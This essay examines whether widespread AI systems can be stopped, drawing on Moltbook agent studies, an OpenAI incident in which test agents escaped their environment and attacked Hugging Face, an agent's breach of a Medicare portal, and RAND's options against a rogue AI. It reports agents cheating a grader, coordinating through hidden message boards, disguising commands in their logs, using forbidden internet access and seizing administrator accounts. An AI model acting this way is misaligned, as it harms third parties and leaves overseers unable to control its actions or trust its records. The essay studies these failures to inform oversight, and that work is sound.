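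I doubt that timing can separate people from agents so neatly. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found that 99 of the 100 busiest long-lasting accounts acted irregularly but far too fast for a person. The busiest had a typical gap of 0.012 seconds between actions. Moltbook also shortened the interval between agents' wake-ups from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of Li's study. An agent that posted every time it woke, with ten four-hour gaps before the change and 80 half-hour gaps after it, would have a ratio of about 1.24. Li's test would therefore count it as human-influenced even though no person had intervened.

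Li's other check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent needed a new login. But Li says in one part of his paper that the human-operated accounts returned first, and in another that the autonomous ones did. The 54.8% figure is therefore a rough guess. The exposed database is stronger evidence because it shows that people could easily have written the famous posts, though it doesn't show that they did.

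People still influenced the agents that posted without prompting. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners wrote files specifying their agents' beliefs, personalities and posting habits, so an agent that worships a lobster may be following its owner's instructions.

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days to find out whether the agents had formed a society. In the threads that had comments, 91.4% of authors never returned to reply, and in 85.6% of those threads no comment received an answer. Only 3.3% of the connections between agents went both ways, compared with 22% to 60% on human networks. The chess community discussed subjects other than chess. Of the agents that had acted at least five times, 92.7% were inactive by the end.

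Other studies differ on how much the agents affected one another. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found many of the statistical patterns of human online communities among about 185,000 active agents. This is compatible with the empty conversations, since a site can have a few hugely popular posts and many ignored ones without any good discussion. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes "interaction without influence", in which agents ignored feedback and no lasting leaders emerged. But *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that agents shifted towards the kinds of content that others upvoted. None of these studies found that the agents as a group were more intelligent than the models they ran on.

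The agents were also poor supervisors of one another. Readers could downvote comments, but only 1,084 of the 6.7 million received a downvote. Zerhoudi and colleagues found agents publishing passwords and other login details, and a classifier marked about 7% of the posts and comments it examined as malicious, though some of those labels will be wrong. This suggests that a large population of AI systems may not police itself unless instructed to.

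Agents regularly downloaded a checklist from Moltbook's server and followed it, so the site's owners could redirect tens of thousands of agents by editing one file. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared agents' behaviour before and after six changes to the site's instruction files, using archived copies. When Moltbook limited what new agents could do, their average number of actions on the first day fell from 33 to 4. After Moltbook redesigned the checklist to instruct agents not to post just because time had passed, the number of posts a day fell by 48%. Suggestions elsewhere in the files, such as upvoting good posts, had little effect until Moltbook made them steps in the checklist.

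These are comparisons over time, so other changes may have contributed. The owners' control was also incomplete. After they banned cryptocurrency promotion from the main community, cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83%, but they later recovered to more than half of all posts in the community. A file that directs every agent is also dangerous if a criminal gets hold of it.

Closing Moltbook would remove the agents' meeting place but would not stop them, because OpenClaw runs on their owners' machines. Stopping them all would require reaching thousands of owners or cutting the agents off from the companies that supplied their models.

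Large groups of agents can sometimes act together. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) suggests that Moltbook's agents didn't because they had no shared task worth coordinating for. It contrasts them with agents in two incidents later in 2026, which had a hard task and a real stake in the outcome, and together achieved things that no single agent could. The Minecraft experiments point to a similar condition, since extra agents helped only when there was useful work for them to do. If this is right, a network whose agents don't coordinate could behave very differently once someone gives it a goal, even if it doesn't grow.

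### What failed and what restored control

The four systems lost different kinds of control, and none of them lost all of it.

| System | What failed | For how long | What restored control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI features | Predicting rare faults before release | Days before Google responded, and months before it restored one feature | Google paused or changed the features |
| Stock market, 2010 | Predicting and directing the trading | About half an hour | An automatic five-second pause; exchanges later cancelled the worst trades |
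| AWS, 2025 | Predicting and directing the automation, and shutting down some machines in the usual way | About 14 and a half hours for most services | Engineers repaired records, limited the workload and switched off automation |
| Moltbook, 2026 | Security, and checking what agents posted | 44 hours offline; the spam continued throughout the 40 days | New logins and stricter instructions, with only partial success |

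How long control was lost depended more on whether the operators had prepared for the failure than on the system's size. Moltbook, much the smallest, still had the same spam problem after 40 days, while Google changed features with billions of potential users in days. The exchange had a rule ready and needed five seconds, whereas AWS had no procedure for its overloaded management program and needed three hours to get it working again.

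In each case, someone also controlled a central point that the rest of the system depended on: Google's data centres, the exchange, AWS's address records or Moltbook's checklist. This suggests that systems like these can be stopped, but we can't infer much from it about a program whose copies run on machines owned by thousands of different people. The operators also wanted to restore their systems as soon as possible. Nobody tried to keep the stock market or AWS switched off, so we don't know how long the people who depend on them would have tolerated it.

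## Incident reports and organisational studies: who can stop a widespread system

The operators in the last section wanted their systems to keep working, and their software wasn't evading their control. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website lets people share AI models and data. The attack tested whether people can stop a large group of AI systems that is doing something nobody asked for.

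### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into software and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to find out what the models could do. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some turned out to be impossible.

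OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without the internet. But the agents all installed software from the same internal service, and some found they could use it to leave one another messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices, reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the main message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

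The agents were trying to cheat. They had quickly worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything, but they expected the grader to check how they had done it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the grader. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

The dates below come from METR, OpenAI's summary and the longer OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

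| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads security staff to the agents' activity, but they advise that the test can continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents overload the shared service, and OpenAI takes it offline |
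| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes testing, and agents build a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network leads it to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

OpenAI therefore took nine days to discover that its own agents were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had by then contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. Hugging Face may also have been lucky, because many of the agents, including every central coordinator that METR identified, stopped running around the start of 12 July for reasons METR doesn't know.

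Other agents kept working on OpenAI's network, and on 19 July they gained full control of a research cluster. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, in the first hours of 20 July, its staff disabled 311 file stores that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. They also blocked the test and initially cut off all outgoing connections from the research environment.

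By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported shutting down everything that used the main model's family, but they had missed one little-used version, which they shut down on 29 July. OpenAI needed nine days to find and stop all the relevant versions, even though it controlled the models.

OpenAI could do this because the models ran on computers it controlled, even while the agents ran code on other companies' servers. If an agent had copied its model to an outside machine, OpenAI would also have needed help from that machine's owner.

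### Why OpenAI didn't stop it sooner

OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any point in May or June. The security staff who looked into the alert on 27 June traced the activity to the right test. Some staff had also seen the message board, but the leaders who dealt with the overloaded service in July didn't understand the board's significance. These failures of communication and judgement could have happened with far fewer agents.

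The amount of material made supervision harder. METR had about 1,300 extremely long records of individual agents' work, so it relied heavily on AI agents to read them. It calls these readers "often-unreliable", and they used about $400,000 worth of computing.

The records weren't entirely trustworthy either, because in at least 96 of them (about 7%) agents had disguised the command they ran as a different one. All the cases METR found were small tests, but it can't rule out having missed better-hidden ones.

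OpenAI already had programs that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it hadn't used them on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the programs after studying this incident.

The test on 27 June continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. Like the stock exchange's five-second pause, this rule can work before anyone understands the problem.

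### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, a few weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines. It got round the restrictions on a statistics website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and gained access to non-public files. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* adds that OpenAI didn't tell the agency that runs the site until 10 September, 84 days later, when it emailed a public mailbox.

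OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach for much of that time. The Geek's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал сайт австралийского правительства*, an article on a small Russian technology site, reports that the company discovered it in August while reviewing its models' behaviour, and that the files contained aggregate statistics, not personal data.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said a single agent was responsible, but OpenAI's statement, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), refers to "models" and to activity on several Australian government websites. More than one agent may have been involved, although one seems to have been enough to get into the Medicare site. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records.

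The smaller incident took much longer to discover. Hundreds of agents overloaded a service and set off alarms, whereas neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the agent on the Medicare site. A system therefore doesn't have to be large to escape supervision, and a large group of agents may be easier to notice because it causes more disruption.

### What the numbers added

If one agent can break into a government website, what did the other 699 contribute at Hugging Face?

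Having more agents means more chances for something unusual to happen. In July, one of the tens of thousands of agents started the board that mattered, and more than 50 others found it within hours.

The board also let agents build on one another's discoveries. One agent found working Hugging Face login details and later a way to extract data from the company's servers. A second agent reproduced the extraction method and posted it, and a third ran its own commands on the servers. When an agent's run ended, its messages stayed on the board for others to use.

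Groups could also run experiments that a lone agent couldn't. Some agents volunteered for tests that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might help the others. Other agents looked for volunteers that had little computing budget left. METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time.

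But the group never achieved its main aim of finding a general way to fool the grader. Agents sometimes blocked one another's work, and METR finds it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. One agent sent about 10% of all the assignments while it was active, so the group seemed to be a poorly run organisation in which a few agents handed out many of the assignments, rather than a single mind.

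Bad decisions also spread through the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. One agent had reasoned that it shouldn't harm another company's systems, but then treated a second agent's "GO" as permission. A few agents refused to take part.

Scale doesn't explain why the agents were prone to break the rules. According to OpenAI, the model that drove most of the attack was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another model in the tests, but OpenAI had trained it to be especially persistent and to work with other agents. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise the systems around them. The model was no smaller, so its size can't explain the difference.

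I think the large number of agents made an existing problem much worse. That problem came from the model's training, the impossible tasks and the missing safeguards.

### What a pause costs

On 25 July, after the attack, OpenAI halted all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. In August, it announced a pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. According to Axios, the pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold when the company published its account of the attack on 26 August.

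OpenAI says the work came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", but it hasn't quantified the cost. It moved staff to security and safety, and some research had to wait for better protections.

These pauses show that a leading AI company can stop its most advanced work when it chooses. But postponing a new model is much easier than shutting down one that people already use. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products stayed online, so customers may have had to wait longer for a new model, but they didn't lose one they were using.

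A pause also does more harm to a company when its competitors keep going. Two weeks is a short delay for most businesses, but a company that expects its rivals to release better models every few months may be reluctant to stop for longer. Competition can therefore discourage people from pausing a system even when the off switch works.

### What a worldwide system depends on

People outside the company can stop a system too, because a worldwide network needs electricity, replacement chips, people to repair its machines and customers to pay for it. Its owner also needs governments to let it operate. In the AWS failure, the software couldn't recover from its errors without engineers.

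A larger system usually depends on more of these people, so more of them could stop it, though there is no guarantee that any of them will. If a data centre uses as much power as an aluminium smelter, its electricity supplier knows where it is and can disconnect it. But the supplier needs to know there is a problem, and must either be willing to break a contract or have a legal order to disconnect the power.

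Organisations also become harder to coordinate as they grow, a problem raised in a forum discussion of *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*. The post treats a company's staff and computers as one intelligent system. By this standard, many organisations are already more capable than any individual at what they are trying to do, and they spend some of their money on becoming more capable still. One commenter objected that organisations gain less and less from each extra person, and another replied that they rule the world anyway.

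Computers can avoid some of these problems. If every machine in a network had to communicate with every other, expanding the network from a thousand machines to a million would increase communication about a millionfold. A participant in the discussion described a database in which machines keep directories of where to find things, and other directories list those directories. Communication then grows roughly in proportion to *n* log *n*, where *n* is the number of machines, so the same expansion increases it only about 2,000-fold. Each machine handles twice as much communication, which is manageable.

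This works because the machines can do most of their work independently, as in a search service. Coordination overhead rose much faster among the agents in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this dependence on people in a broader argument that AI can be kept under control. They distinguish what an AI can do from how much power it has to affect the world. A system gets much of its power when people connect it to bank accounts, machinery or other software, and people can refuse to connect it until it has proved reliable in less important work.

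They apply this to the paperclip story. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them or ignores traffic laws, its owner will shut it down and redesign it, so it will never get the chance to run a factory, let alone use up the Earth.

The attack on Hugging Face partly contradicts this. The agents gained access to Hugging Face's servers and administrator rights over OpenAI's systems, both of which people had meant to withhold. OpenAI should also have stopped the agents after their earlier misbehaviour, but it resumed the tests two days after taking the overloaded service offline.

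Still, the agents relied on what OpenAI had given them, including computing power, a shared service and a test with few safeguards. Once the company took these away, the agents could do nothing more. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people can limit an AI's power by controlling how they deploy it, but this requires good security and managers who act on warnings.

### When nobody can afford to stop

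Refusing to give AI power may also become too expensive. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of society without any AI seizing it. Companies and governments have to give some weight to what people want because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of this work, they will have less reason to do so. Governments funded by oil revenue, for example, already depend less on their citizens' taxes.

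Competition makes it hard for any one company to stop using AI. Suppose two delivery companies use AI that reduces their costs by 5%, and competition has lowered their prices until each keeps £3 of every £100 it charges. If one switches the AI off, its costs rise from £97 to about £102 and it loses money on every delivery. The company can still switch the AI off, but it might go bankrupt.

If both companies switch off together, they can both raise their prices, and customers pay about 5% more. So a regulator can make a shutdown affordable by requiring it of everyone at once, as when a stock market halts trading. This requirement is harder to impose when the competitors are in different countries, and harder still when they are governments that fear falling behind in a war.

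Each year of successful use also makes a shutdown more expensive, even if the AI never improves. If the companies stopped using AI after a month, they could ask their former route planners to come back. After ten years, those people would have found other jobs or retired, and new staff would need training. The companies might also have designed their warehouses and vehicles around the AI.

Kulveit and colleagues thus have a good answer to the claim that people can simply withhold power from AI. But their argument is mostly about a future in which AI can replace people throughout the economy, so it depends more on capability and competition than on size. They don't show that today's networks can do this. The decision on 27 June to let the ExploitGym test continue isn't an example either. OpenAI's staff didn't think stopping was necessary, and nothing in the company's account suggests they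 thought the drawbacks of stopping were too great.

### One owner or many

For now, most of the machines that train the largest models are easy to find. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) covers 500 AI supercomputers. Companies owned about 80% of their computing power, and about 75% of it was in the United States and 15% in China. The data cover only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so the true shares may be different. If they are roughly right, the US and Chinese governments have authority over most of the places where anyone could train a leading model.

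Running a finished model requires much less equipment. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can just about hold the trillion-parameter model from the earlier copying example, and a cluster of 200,000 could hold about 15,000 copies. A company with all 15,000 copies in one data centre can stop them by cutting the power to that building. This isn't possible if 15,000 owners each have one copy, even though the total amount of processing is the same.

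Suppose 10,000 people download a model that later turns out to be dangerous. If 99% of them delete it when the authorities ask, about 100 copies will remain. The authorities could find some of these, but they might never be sure they had found them all. Anyone who still had a copy could also make more.

The remaining copies would have only 1% of the original processing power. This reduction might remove most of the danger if the model was dangerous only because thousands of copies were working together, but it would make little difference if a single copy could help a criminal design a weapon.

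The popular claim that sheer scale can make an AI system uncontrollable has a problem, because a system that gets its power from its size has to keep most of its machines, and large groups of machines are hard to hide. A system that can survive on a few ordinary computers is much harder to eliminate, but its power can't come from size alone.

### Options of last resort

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, considered what the United States could do if a dangerous AI had already spread around the world. He assumes in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) that the AI is an imminent threat to humanity and could keep running without human maintainers. He looks for measures that could work worldwide and that one country could take quickly on its own.

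The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, sending electromagnetic pulses towards the ground that might destroy electronic equipment. Each pulse would be strong over a fairly small area, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Nobody knows how much equipment they would destroy. A metal-sided building without windows reduces the strength of the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive while the electricity grid around them failed. Other countries could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and respond with their own weapons.

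Shutting down the internet would be less violent but still extremely harmful, because banks, emergency services, traffic control and power stations use it. Vermeer considers disrupting the systems that direct internet traffic or look up addresses, as well as physically disconnecting the places where networks meet. He thinks a complete physical shutdown is impossible in the time available, because the internet has more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and over 1,000 exchange points, along with satellites and private connections.

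Even a successful shutdown would only stop the copies from spreading and communicating. People would still have to find and delete them, and organise this without the internet. The AI might cope better than we would. The address system exists largely because people find names easier to remember than numbers, and a capable AI could use the numbers.

Vermeer's third option is to fight the AI with other software. One kind of program would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the AI needs. Another would search for copies of the AI and delete them. This approach could do less damage than the other two options, and the second program would have an advantage because its owners could run it on whole data centres. But a program with enough freedom to defeat a dangerous AI might itself be hard to control, and nobody has built one that would work.

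He concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together before a crisis and try to prevent one. This is about the best evidence available that people might be unable to stop a widespread AI, but his conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions that the AI is already everywhere, extremely capable and able to do without people.

Vermeer also deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he says would probably be better when people know where the AI is running. These measures can work even if nobody understands the system. We can therefore learn little from his study about whether Google's managers, or the American government, could shut down Google's network.

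People may not know at first whose system to switch off. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who was responsible. Hugging Face faced the same difficulty in July. It could block the agents from its own servers without knowing where they came from, but it couldn't stop them from attacking someone else. OpenAI could stop them, but it made the connection only after finding stolen login details and contacting Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them.
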